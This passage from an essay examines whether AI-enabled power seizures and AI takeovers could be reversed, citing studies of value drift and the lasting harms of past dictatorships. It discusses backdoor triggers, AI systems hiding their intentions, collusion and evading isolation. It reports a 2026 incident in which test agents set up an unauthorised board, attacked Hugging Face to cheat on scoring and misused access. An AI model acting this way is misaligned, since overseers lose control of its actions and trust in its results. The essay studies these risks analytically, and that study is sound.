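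Finnveden and colleagues propose using voters with somewhat different backgrounds to address the independence problem. But systems that look different may have the same leanings. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one language model to favour the survey answers of one social group over another, such as Democrats over Republicans. These teacher models then answered 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller models from three families on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned towards their teacher's group, although the training questions contained no opinions. So a ruler who used one trusted system to train all his voters might give them a shared fault that he could not find by reading the training data.

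### Goals that shift as systems learn

Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but not that its goals stay the same while it learns. A system that runs an economy has to learn constantly. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else people know, so new experience can change them, and the same may be true of AGI.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards against such drift. An institution could reset systems that do short tasks to a tested state, perhaps every day. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors that have less information about the task but can veto anything dangerous. For an important decision, the institution could start several unaltered copies of the original system and give each the evidence in a different order. The order should not affect their verdicts. If it did, a majority vote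 would remove drift that was merely random.

If some argument reliably destabilised the AI copies, the institution could train a simple filter to recognise it and keep it away from every other system. In the extreme, it could ban moral philosophy or halt technological progress. A society that did this might never leave Earth, which is partly why "AGI and Lock-in" makes its claim about millions of years more confidently than its claim about trillions. A ruler who mainly wanted to keep his position might well accept that limit.

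Testing an AI system's behavior cannot reveal every kind of disloyalty. A system could behave well until it was shown the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could produce them. Inspectors would have to find such a trigger by examining the system's internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

It is also unclear what counts as drift. Suppose a founder orders that every adult shall have one vote, and two centuries later some adults are digital minds that can copy themselves a thousand times. An unaltered copy of the founder's system would have to decide whether each duplicate gets a vote. It would first need to learn two centuries of history, mostly from records kept by the systems it is supposed to check for drift.

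### How stable today's models are

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new AI system returns to its assigned goal after taking over from one that has drifted. They told AI agents to maximise the profits of a simulated fund while messages and news urged them to reduce emissions instead. Recent models kept to the profit goal for thirty steps with almost no deviation, and only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after those thirty steps, several continued to deviate from the profit goal.

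In a longer version, GPT-4o-mini had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profit. Most of the models that took over from it recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they did not sell the shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across these tests. Each result rests on ten runs, and unclear instructions explained some of the drift. Even so, an institution that started an unaltered copy of a model and showed it a corrupted record could not count on it to correct the drift.

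Stability under direct pressure seems to be improving quickly. In the original version of this test, which Arike and colleagues described in *Technical Report* (2025), every model drifted to some degree over long tasks. Models also drift in conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) describes models that gradually left their usual helpful character and began to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the models' internal activity within set limits and replayed the same user messages, the models behaved much better. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that this drift is particularly noticeable when users are vulnerable or when the conversation turns to reflection on itself. This could be a problem for a ruler, because an institution checking its systems for drift would have to ask them that kind of reflective question.

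Training can change a model's values more permanently than conversation can. Bhatia and colleagues found in *Value Drifts* (2025) that models acquire their values early in supervised fine-tuning, when they learn from example answers. Later training on which answers people prefer did little to change those values.

Liu and colleagues gave eleven versions of a model different degrees of political leaning, then tried to remove it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of Democratic and Republican answers made every version neutral. Training on preferred and rejected answers with an even mix left the models' leanings close to where they had started. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for answers it generates, did not restore neutrality with any mix.

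The order of training also affected how easily others could change a model's answers. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer changed 2 per cent of answers from a model that had leaned Republican from the start, and 58 per cent from one that had been neutral throughout. Retraining on the other side's answers worked better than the instruction on models that had started with a clear leaning. It changed 20 to 28 per cent of answers if the models had kept that leaning throughout, and up to 84 per cent if later training had altered it.

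These results come from small models and concern survey opinions, so they are weak evidence about an AGI with goals of its own. They are consistent with the view that a developer can instil values that resist persuasion, but not with the view that such values resist retraining. A ruler would therefore have to guard access to the systems' training at least as closely as the systems themselves.

### Rulers who never die and subjects who agree

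MacAskill adds mechanisms that do not depend on a machine interpreting a constitution. One is an end to ageing. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one brain could conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

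A ruler could also design his subjects. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents might choose their children's preferences too. Subjects designed to support the regime would need no surveillance, so a dictatorship could last without being totalitarian. The hidden opposition in Kuran's model of revolution would not exist. Even without a dictator, each generation might give the next its own moral views and so end a common source of moral change.

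The ruler could modify himself as well. If neuroscience or the editing of digital minds allowed people to make their own beliefs permanent, a zealot could make his faith immune to evidence. He could also give himself a desire to keep that faith, so that he would not later undo the change. This would remove an old hope about dictators, that power or old age might soften them.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which a regime becomes more stable faster than threats to it arrive. A government likely to last ten years might use them to make itself likely to last another twenty, and then use those to secure the next forty. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

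Even if the periods keep doubling, the regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks of falling in each period add up to a finite total. The same condition applied to the falling hazard rates discussed earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10 per cent in every period, however long. The regime then has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving the first ten periods, which cover 10,230 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81 per cent.

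### What might still unsettle such a regime

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software also degrades over time, even though it does not die. Many immortal beings could also keep competing with one another, and evolution would then shape their values. Hanson thinks one power could freeze everyone's values only if a single AI advanced far ahead of the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely.

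Hanson's examples apply less well to a ruler who already dominates the world. Firms change partly because new people with their own aims replace the old ones, and AI staff would prevent that. Software rots largely because everything around it changes, and a dominant ruler could slow that change. His objection is much stronger if several powers survive, since each would have to keep learning to compete. Finnveden and colleagues reply that competition would select values less strongly once AI could pursue any goal equally well, because a cruel regime and a kind one could use the same AI generals and engineers. That may be true of strategy, but a regime that banned whole fields of research to protect its goals would still fall behind one that did not.

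Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously in *Weak point in “most important century”*, but he too worries about competition, and he calls his own case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove ageing, generational change and much of the disorder that has weakened governments, but sees no particular reason why it would stop governments from attacking one another. The attacks might stop if one power took a decisive lead, if the great powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Otherwise, military competition might still make the future fairly predictable, because aggressive and hard-working beings would spread at the expense of the rest.

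Karnofsky also gives a reason to expect lock-in that doesn't depend on any particular ruler. An open society can lock itself in at any time and would then find it hard to open up again, so given enough time, most societies would end up locked in. This follows only if the chance of an open society choosing lock-in stays high enough for long enough. A society could try to lower that chance, for example with a constitution that bars anyone from making other laws permanent, although that rule would itself be a small lock-in.

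Rulers may also change their own minds. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might give up power or think hard about his values, but considers both less likely than in a society where people have to justify themselves to critics. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that reflection comes more naturally from dealing with other people, and that past dictators have had terrifying personalities. A ruler who wanted to be able to change his mind would need a way to change the orders he had given his AI systems. This would make his rule less secure, because his enemies could try to persuade, deceive or impersonate him.

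The most hopeful objection is that careful thought might lead everyone to similar moral conclusions, whatever their starting point. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, if it did, institutions that took philosophy seriously could not be made to keep many different sets of values. Their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some questions, but a ruler who had taken power for himself is among the people most likely to refuse.

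### Leaving room for change

The methods that could preserve a ruler's wishes could also preserve a people's right to change its laws. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in ways its founders endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. AI systems could put down an armed revolt and still carry out an amendment that a majority had passed. But voting would then be the people's only way to force a change, and if somebody rigged the vote, they could not fall back on a general strike or a mutiny.

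The systems would also have to recognise a valid change of orders. In one of their tests, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with a low-emissions goal after fifteen steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers had edited the original instructions without announcing the change, so those models may not have noticed it. A constitutional amendment would be publicised more, but a usurper might also publicise a forged one.

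MacAskill calls a good intermediate state "viatopia", meaning a society that has not settled on an ideal future but can steer itself towards one. He told Wiblin that it resembles the American Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left later generations to experiment. Responding to an earlier version of this idea, Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This danger seems real for any single world authority. It would be smaller if several countries each kept enough force to resist the others, though they might then compete too hard to reflect at all.

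A more radical proposal is to give the AI systems themselves values that can change. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided the systems revise their moral views in response to good arguments. The pseudonymous blogger thinks the alternatives are bad. Fixing present values would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. If nobody guides how values change, the ones that spread best will prevail, whether or not they are good.

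Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and have already made good decisions when less was at stake. An early handover should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Governments could also require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan. That check would be weaker if the systems had learned from one another's answers, given what Liu and colleagues found about student and teacher models.

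Some AI developers already lean this way. The essay quotes Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which treats ethics as a subject of continuing inquiry. Anthropic hopes Claude will be good according to a true, universal ethics, if there is one. If not, the standard is the privileged consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, if such a consensus exists. If neither exists, the standard is the guidance's own ideals, as further reflection would refine them.

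It is hard to tell reflection from drift. A system that announces a new moral view after months of reading may have found a better argument or may have gone wrong, and the people checking it may be unable to follow its reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over much wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But everyone agrees on who has won a chess game, whereas people would have to trust the system's ethical judgement to accept the evidence that it was good. This is a strong reason to keep the handover reversible for longer than the comparison suggests.

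A person who has seized power would be very unlikely to install AI systems that might one day conclude that he should step down. He might inherit some, but they could obstruct him only as long as he could not retrain them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of supervised fine-tuning could shift even the most one-sided model to either side, so whoever controlled the training of such systems could probably also remove the values that led them to obstruct him.

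## When AI systems hold the power themselves

A human ruler can retrain AI systems that obstruct him. If AI systems took power in pursuit of their own goals, people would have to defeat them before retraining them. No such takeover has happened, so the evidence on whether people could reverse one consists of arguments, some experiments and an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that no person had ordered.

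### While machines still need people

AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling, and people still do most of the making, installing and repairing of this equipment. If AI systems seized power under these conditions, people would still have a lot of power over them. Electricians could disconnect data centres, chip makers could stop deliveries, and armies could bomb the data centres that kept running. The software might survive on hidden servers, but a few copies on a few machines could not govern a country.

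Suppose machines can do 95 of the 100 jobs needed to run power stations and chip factories. If everyone who does the other five went on strike, production would still stop, because every one of the jobs is essential. But the strike would defeat the machines only if their stocks of fuel and parts ran out before they had learned the five jobs and before the strikers had to give in. If the stocks last eighteen months, the machines need two years to learn, and people can manage for three months without electricity, the strike fails because people give in first. Cutting power to the data centres while keeping homes and hospitals supplied would work better, but grid operators would have to prepare for that in advance.

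Some workers might help the machines without knowing whose orders they were following. In the introduction to her podcast interview with AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez describes a possible step towards a robot economy in which AI far more capable than humans coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to automate the remaining jobs themselves, because the first to build a robot economy would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

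Once machines could mine, make chips and repair one another, a strike by human workers would not affect them. Kokotajlo expects this path to end by default in an AI takeover and human extinction, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people. He sees a roughly 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future, in which countries agree on limits to AI development and verify them through hardware. It is very uncertain when machines would become this independent, because the supply chain is long and the last few human jobs in it could take much longer to automate than the rest.

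An AI system that planned carefully would hide its intentions until it was likely to succeed, so people might have very little time to reverse a takeover once they knew about it. But waiting is risky for the AI too, since its developers could discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. A system that expected this might act early, despite poor odds. An early attempt would be the easiest kind to reverse, and it would warn people of the danger.

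Foreign governments seldom care enough about a human usurper to remove him, but they would have a strong reason to act against an AI usurper that might spread to their own computers. But if they ran their armies on copies of the same model, they could not be sure which side those copies would take.

### Whether AI rulers would fall out

A human ruler's allies have something to fight over, because each wants power for himself. Copies of one AI system might all want the same things to happen in the world and not care which copy brought them about. The earlier rule for an ally deciding whether to attempt a coup, s > 1 − w, shows how much this could matter. Here s is the coup's chance of success and w the risk of losing his position by waiting, with the position worth 1. If losing it is worth v instead of 0, because the winner will pursue some of the same goals, and a fight costs c whoever wins,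 the ally should act when

s > 1 − w + c/(1 − v).

For a minister who would lose everything, v is 0. If w is 0.6 and c is 0.05, he should act once the chance of success exceeds 45 per cent. For a copy that shares nearly all of the winner's goals, v might be 0.95. The last term is then 1, so the copy should never start a fight, even if it is certain to lose its position by waiting.

This result depends on the copies having goals about the world. If each copy's goal is instead to keep itself running or to maximise its own score, two identical copies have as much reason to fight as two human generals. Copies that do different jobs for years may also learn different things and come to disagree.

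Systems from different developers would have more to fight over, but they might prefer a bargain. If two equally strong systems were competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20, each could expect 40 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any division that gave each more than 40. They would fight only if they disagreed about who was stronger, or if one was gaining power and the other could not trust it to keep the bargain. Human ruling groups have the same trust problem. AI systems might solve it by inspecting one another's code, although a system could not easily verify that the code it saw was the code running.

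If people still controlled something that could decide a contest between AI systems, such as a large share of the electricity, each side might offer them rights in return for support. Without that leverage, they would probably gain as little as the peoples of Alexander's empire did when his generals divided it. A war between AI systems with advanced weapons could also kill a great many bystanders.

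### Can people keep AI systems from colluding?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI systems would not automatically cooperate with one another against people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes dividing work among many specialised systems, an idea he returns to in his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. Humans would choose a plan, and other systems would carry it out and monitor the results. No individual system would have to be trustworthy, because any one critic could expose a deceptive proposal.

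Drexler expects collusion between AI systems to be hard when it needs many participants, when a single defector can ruin it, and when the systems have different histories and opposing objectives. Designers could also limit which systems exchange information, and have each system answer a single question with no memory of earlier questions. He thinks a company that wants reliable answers has good reason to use varied systems and independent critics, even apart from preventing collusion.

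The usual reply is that twenty systems much cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate that the designers had not foreseen. The systems might not need to exchange messages if each could predict that the others would reason as it did. This reply is strongest when the systems have lasting goals and know about one another. Drexler's design is meant to avoid such systems, but companies already sell agents that work for long periods and remember what they have done.

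His argument is also much more useful before a takeover than after one. While people decide which AI systems run and what those systems may know, they can have some systems criticize what others propose. AI systems that had already taken power would make these decisions themselves, and they would have strong reasons to remove any arrangement that made it hard for them to cooperate.

### The attack of July 2026

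In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI under control. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

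OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had received impossible tasks. About 1,200 used a message board that agents had set up without permission, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

Most of the other 500 cannot have been active on the board while the attack was spreading, so they should not be counted as refusals. Of the 533 agents that were active then, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided some of the most damaging steps but kept using access it should not have had. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

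Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents depended on computers that other people controlled, so they could not keep themselves running. But the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, and the investigation did not cover how it ended.

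| Condition that makes collusion easier, according to Drexler | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | About 1,200 used the board, but a handful could make progress |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | The one agent known to have refused did not stop the others |
| The systems are similar | About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on one model |
| They can communicate freely | OpenAI meant to isolate them, but they found a shared channel |
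| They act repeatedly and see what others do | Many ran for days and read one another's messages |

The incident is therefore weak evidence against Drexler, since it met most of the conditions under which he expects collusion. But it does show that agents can get around the isolation his approach partly relies on. The agents' behaviour also fits the idea that similar systems have little to fight over. Some ruined their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, though a few did so after considerable pressure. However, coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and impersonation became enough of a problem that agents developed a way to sign their messages.

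The evidence has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from data that OpenAI selected, although they checked that it covered most of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. They could not question the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read the records. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out deception. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Above all, these agents were trying to pass a test, while systems that held power for years would have much more to divide among themselves.

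### Change without improvement

An AI regime's goals might also change without anyone defeating it, because its systems learned from experience or trained successors that differed from them. The previous section described how a ruler might try to prevent this. If that failed, people could not count on the new goals being better for them. Dictatorships have softened partly because officials were tired of purges, envied freer countries or expected to win elections. None of these motives would obviously lead AI systems to restore human government.

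Change could also make matters permanently worse. In an invented example, each new generation of AI has a 1-in-500 chance of having goals that lead it to restore human government and a 1-in-50 chance of having goals that lead it to kill everyone. The chance that restoration comes first is then 0.002/(0.002 + 0.02), or about 9 per cent. More frequent successions would bring either outcome sooner without improving the odds.

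The odds would be better if the systems began with values close to human ones and revised them by careful reflection. But such systems might drift away from those values. They would face their own alignment problem whenever they built a successor, and might put off building one if they could not solve it. Such delays would make both good and bad changes rarer.

A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay comparing human and AI takeover suggests an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, after which people could elect a different model or end the arrangement. He asked Claude Sonnet 3.6 whether a more powerful version of itself might accept the role, and it answered that it would want to hand power back safely. A model's prediction about itself in a friendly conversation is poor evidence of how a ruling system would behave. People could enforce the end of the term only if they had kept the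 means to switch the guardian off.

### Comparing a human ruler with an AI ruler

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson first compares a randomly chosen person with a future AI system and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward models for appearing kind and honest and can monitor their behaviour far more closely than society can monitor a person's. He concedes that future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

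However, people and AI systems with worse values are more likely to seize power. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AI than about human values, which makes this selection effect stronger for AI. To illustrate, suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the average human usurper scores −2.4 and the average AI usurper −3.6. The AI systems that seized power would then have worse values on average than the people who did, even though AI systems overall have better values than people.

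Davidson then corrects this picture, arguing that whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad. Humans who seize power, by contrast, are probably unusually self-obsessed, and some might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects AI to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

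The reasons for preferring an AI ruler look weaker when we ask whether anyone could remove it. An AI that had seized power would have shown that it did not accept correction, so people could not expect it to step down even if its values were decent. Its competence would also make it less likely to make the mistakes that have ended many dictatorships, such as losing a war or calling an election it could not win. By contrast, the AI systems serving a human ruler would still take orders, so a rival who captured his means of command could redirect them, and the ruler himself could order them to protect a free election.

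Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that AI would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, which is permanent, while the situation of people who survive under a tyrant could still improve. A critic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might kill over 95 per cent of humanity. The participant thought that most of what people want, including love and other people's fear, has to come from other humans. Nobody can settle this from experience, since every ruler so far has needed other people.

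A human takeover therefore seems more likely to be reversible, because some people would probably survive it and the ruler's machines would still take orders. It might also be crueller while it lasted. Even if Davidson is right about which kind of ruler would treat people better, that gives them no reason to expect an AI ruler to let them choose again.

### Coups that hand power to the machines

It may be hard to tell whether a human or AI systems have taken over, because a coup leader who has to trust his AI systems could let misaligned ones seize power for themselves. If the systems handed power to him instead, Finnveden would take this as a sign that alignment was going fairly well.

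The strength of that sign depends on how likely a disloyal system would be to hand over power and wait. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance beforehand that the systems are loyal, and that loyal systems always hand over power. If disloyal systems would do so 10 per cent of the time, a handover raises the chance of loyalty to 91 per cent. If they would do so 80 per cent of the time, because a human figurehead was useful to them, it raises the chance only to 56 per cent. Another participant in the debate made this objection, and Finnveden accepted that it blurs the distinction. The leader might believe he was in charge while AI systems that were almost certain to end up in control used him to make international politics easier.

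Opponents of the coup would then have to decide whom to target. Arresting the leader would remove the actual ruler only if his AI systems were loyal to him; otherwise he would be a figurehead. A figurehead might become an ally, because he would know a lot about the systems and have a strong reason to help shut them down. But he might not discover that they were disloyal until they had stopped obeying his orders.

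### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose control without any person or AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit and co-authors introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they contrast it with the sudden loss of control that earlier accounts of AI takeover usually describe.

In this scenario, competition leads companies to replace workers with AI, and similar pressures affect governments and culture. Each change weakens people's ability to resist the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting policies would make those companies richer. Hadshar's scenario of concentrated power leaves a few oligarchs in charge, but here even executives might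 have little choice about automating, because those who kept human staff would lose business to rivals who replaced theirs.

None of the four degrees of reversal fits this case well, since there may be no ruler to remove and no broken rule to restore. People would have to change the terms of competition, perhaps by reserving certain decisions for humans or by taxing AI-run companies and sharing out the proceeds. A country that did this alone could fall far behind its rivals. If its economy grew by 7 per cent a year while a rival that started at the same size grew by 10, it would be half the rival's size after 25 years. Taking influence back might therefore require an agreement among competing states, which each would be tempted to break.

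Whether people could manage this is disputed. A slow decline leaves time to notice and respond while elections and courts are still in place. But the doubts about Hadshar's scenario apply here too, since people might lose the power to strike before they saw the need to. Even faithful AI advisers might not help, if each company's adviser correctly told it to automate before its rivals did.

Kulveit and co-authors' scenario also depends on AI progress continuing without interruption while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies this assumption in its criticism of that scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A long chip shortage or an agreed pause could interrupt progress while employers and governments still needed people. If progress did continue until AI ran most factories and armies, people would also have lost most of their means of resisting a sudden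 takeover by those systems.

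## Which harms can be repaired after power changes hands

People who take power back from a ruler or from machines inherit whatever happened in the meantime. Some harms, such as censorship, end on the day the regime does. On 25 April 1974, hours after officers moved against the Portuguese dictatorship, the Lisbon newspaper *República* announced on its front page that no censor had seen the edition. Other harms outlast the regime, but a later government can reduce them by returning a confiscated house, replacing judges the regime controlled or slowly rebuilding trust. Deaths, lost years and destroyed cultures are permanent. Russia drove the Ubykh people out of the Caucasus in 1864, and the last fluent speaker of their language died in Turkey in 1992. Linguists had recorded the language, but nobody grows up speaking it.

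One policy can cause all three kinds of harm. A new government can free a political prisoner at once and compensate him over time, but it cannot give him back the ten years he spent in a cell.

### Why an early reversal may come too late

Chile's official commissions counted about 3,200 people killed or made to disappear under Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in September 1973. More than half of these cases date from the last months of that year. If the regime had fallen at the end of 1973, Chileans would have escaped sixteen more years of dictatorship, but most of those 3,200 people would already have been dead.

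New rulers often kill the most people at the start, while their opponents are still organised and their own hold on power is uncertain. If the number of killings halves every year, three quarters of them happen in the first two years, so a reversal after two years prevents only the remaining quarter. But some regimes become deadlier later. The famine of 1932–34 in Soviet Ukraine began about fifteen years after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, so an early reversal might have prevented it.

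### What surveillance left behind

In the 1980s about one in a hundred East Germans secretly informed on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi, the security ministry. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured how this spying affected people after East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

The Stasi did not recruit informers at random, so a simple comparison of all counties is misleading. In that comparison, people trusted strangers slightly more where there had been more informers. Districts could not make their own laws, but Stasi offices in some districts recruited much more heavily than in others. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, using only the differences in informer numbers that came from how heavily the rest of each district was spied on.

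They report that an increase of one standard deviation in informers per head, a little over a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation and made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. It also reduced their income by 84 euros a month, about as much as 0.6 fewer years of schooling would, and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

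Political interest was lower from the start, while the economic losses became clear by the mid-1990s. The effects seem to have weakened after 2005, though by then more than half of the original respondents had left the survey. Even the less heavily watched counties had informers, so if surveillance harmed them too, the comparison understates the total damage.

### What people learned to want and to hide

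Dictatorships can also change what people want. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) treated the division of Germany as an experiment, because the Allies drew the border without regard to what Germans on either side believed. In 1997 and 2002, East Germans were more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, the old and the unemployed. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the difference to disappear almost completely in 20 to 40 years.

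That forecast now looks too optimistic. When the same survey repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still about ten percentage points more likely to want the state to support the sick. At the pace since 2002, this gap would take another 98 years to close. Even people born after reunification tended to share their eastern parents' views. About three million people had left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to go. But this would not easily explain why years of exposure to the regime mattered. Although wanting a generous welfare state is not a harm in itself, the finding shows that decades after a regime has gone, it can still influence what people vote for.

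*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) examines how the Ukrainian famine affected later political behaviour in 386 districts. More than three million people died after officials responded to poor harvests by confiscating food and stopping villagers from leaving to look for it. Bad weather made the famine deadlier in some districts than in others, and the paper uses these differences to separate the famine's effects from those of local politics.

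| Years | Behaviour | Could Moscow punish opposition? | Effect of doubling the famine death rate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Opposition to Soviet partisans | Mostly not | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against Soviet candidates | Yes | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Protests against Soviet rule | Less and less | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | No | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests under the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych | No | +0.50 |

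The two protest results are the least reliable, because they nearly disappear without the weather adjustment. The overall pattern fits Kuran's account, in which people hide their views while the government seems strong. People in the districts that had suffered most seemed loyal in the 1950s but still resented what they had suffered.

Similarly, a 2017 survey of eastern Ukraine found that people who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, except in places those groups had recently controlled for long periods. Fear therefore seems to depend partly on whether people expect the old punishments to return. A new government that keeps the old security forces may also prolong that fear. The damage may also extend to institutions that had no part in the repression. *Stalin’s Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression* (Zhukov and Talibova,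 2016) matched millions of Soviet arrest records to Russian voting results from 2003 to 2012 and concluded that repression can erode trust in later political institutions for generations.

### Constitutions that departing rulers write

Some parts of a regime outlast it because its rulers planned for them to. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, argue that departing rulers often write the rules of the democracy that follows. They may give themselves immunity, appoint legislators, choose a favourable electoral system, fill a constitutional court, or require very large majorities for any change. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, count 77 transitions to democracy between 1946 and 2004, of which 37 kept an autocratic constitution.

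Pinochet's government wrote Chile's constitution in 1980 and had voters approve it in a plebiscite without an electoral register. The text provided for a second plebiscite eight years later on a single candidate whom the military commanders would choose. They chose Pinochet, who lost with 44 per cent of the vote. He gave up the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army for another eight years, and the constitution barred the elected president from dismissing him. He then became a senator for life.

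His supporters also had an advantage in congress. Under an election law from the dictatorship's last years, each district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it received twice as many votes as the next list. So a list with 35 per cent could win as many seats as one with 65 per cent. In the 1989 election Pinochet's opponents won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, or 58 per cent. The constitution added nine appointed senators, which reduced the opponents' share to 47 per cent. Amending most of the constitution required three fifths of both houses, and amending the most protected chapters required two thirds.

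Chile took fifteen years to remove the main protections. A 2005 reform abolished the appointed senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. By then centre-left presidents had influenced who held the appointed seats, so the right had less reason to defend them. Congress replaced the two-seat electoral system in 2015. Voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so Chile still uses a heavily amended version of the 1980 text. That text has lasted partly because Pinochet's allies protected it and partly because voters disliked the alternatives.

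Rules left by an old regime can also protect the wealth of its elites. Another study by Albertus and Menaldo, whose abstract is reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, found that democracies redistributed more when they avoided a constitution written by outgoing elites. In their book, they attribute South Africa's high inequality partly to concessions to the apartheid government, including five years of power-sharing and job protection for its officials and soldiers. But they also describe corruption among the new elite, so the transition deal is at most one cause.

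It is less obvious why a new majority would respect such deals. Geddes doubted that they explain much, because nobody can enforce them after democratisation, as Albertus and Menaldo (2014) note. In Chile, the army's continued strength was a large part of the reason. Myanmar's 2008 constitution protected the generals mainly because they still had the means to defend it. It gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for major amendments. After the National League for Democracy won the 2015 election, it could pass laws but not carry them out in areas the army controlled. In 2021 the army overthrew the elected government.

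### Trials, truth commissions and amnesties

Governments that replace a repressive regime have several ways to deal with its crimes. *Justice, Truth, Peace*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), lists punishing wrongdoers, compensating victims or returning their property, and purging the administration. Many governments also set up truth commissions, and many grant amnesties.

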